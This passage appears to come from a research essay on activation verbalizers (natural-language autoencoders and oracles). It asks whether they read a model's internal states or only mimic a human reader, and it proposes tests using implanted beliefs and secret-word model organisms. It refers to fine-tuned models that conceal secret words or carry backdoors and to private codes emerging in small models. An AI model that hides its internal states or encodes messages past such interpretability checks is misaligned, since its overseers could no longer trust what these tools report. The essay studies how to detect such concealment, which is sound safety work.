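where the KL divergence measures how far V's choice of words has moved from V₀'s, and β sets the size of the penalty. V₀ learned to write what Claude thought a language model would have in mind. Any departure from that has to earn its place through better reconstruction, and a single claim earns very little, as the experiments with altered explanations showed. Skipping the warm start isn't an easy alternative. In early runs without one, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

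Reconstruction also resembles a proposal that many contestants sent to the Alignment Research Center, to reward a reporter for helping a second AI guess the predictor's activations. The counterexamples were reporters that passed information through their phrasing, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people couldn't check. The center considered the harder versions of these counterexamples a substantial extra assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that only those versions could defeat. But false descriptions survived NLA training in later experiments, and private codes appeared in small models, so the problem isn't purely theoretical.

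Researchers could measure the push towards the truth directly, without using the verbalizer. They would write two explanations that differ only in the city and run both through the reconstructor. With e for the reconstruction error, they would calculate

[e(Paris) − e(Rome)] on the trained model's activations − [e(Paris) − e(Rome)] on the original model's activations

A clearly positive result across many implanted beliefs would mean the reward favours the model's belief over the common one. A result near zero would mean that leaving out human answers does little to stop the verbalizer from simulating a human reader.

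If researchers ask the target model afterwards whether it thought it was in an evaluation, it can reread the whole transcript and draw conclusions that it hadn't drawn at the time. An NLA's verbalizer receives only a single activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes it less able to add inferences of its own. The poor quality of text recovered from single activations gives their argument some support.

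A human simulator may need less information than a text inverter, because it needs only what a person would conclude, and the target model may represent that compactly. The Alignment Research Center makes the same point about proposals to show the reporter a random selection of the predictor's activations. If simulating a person takes fewer activations than translating, any selection large enough for translation is also large enough for simulation. Having less information can also lead to more guessing. For example, a verbalizer that recovers only the name Mohammad Aziz can guess "Pakistan" from the name.

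Researchers are also removing this limit from newer verbalizers. Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers at the chosen position, plus a weighted average of the activations at all earlier positions. Adding the earlier positions clearly helped with only one evaluation, naming a book's historical period, which a good reader can do from the text. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles make up less when they receive more activations. Giving verbalizers more activations is sensible, but it weakens the argument from limited input.

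The best empirical argument that verbalizers can do more than simulate a human reader comes from model organisms. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on the original models, but the oracles still named secret words and users' genders that fine-tuned copies were concealing. A verbalizer that only simulated human readers would have failed to name them.

It is less clear how far these successes generalize. A secret word is easy to put into language, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some internal states may not be. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even though other methods can find the trigger in the activations. The successes are also consistent with a verbalizer that translates activations accurately only when its output can be checked, since the researchers already knew the secrets.

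The text in these tests also gave no answer, so it couldn't conflict with the model's internal state. Verbalizers have done worse on the shuffled biographies, where the text suggests a wrong answer. But those facts may also be harder to find in the activations, so the comparison doesn't prove that the text caused the worse results.

Existing secret-word models could be used to test for this kind of simulation. Researchers would give a model that hides "moon" two passages of similar length, one neutral and one full of harbours, sails and anchors. They would use a probe to confirm that "moon" is equally easy to read from the activations over both passages, then tell the verbalizer that the model is hiding a word and ask for it. If the verbalizer answers "moon" after the neutral passage but "ship" after the nautical one, it can read the secret but gives the answer a person would give when the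 text suggests one. If it answers "moon" both times, but "ship" when the activations come from an ordinary model reading the nautical passage, its answers follow the model's internal state even when the text suggests another word.
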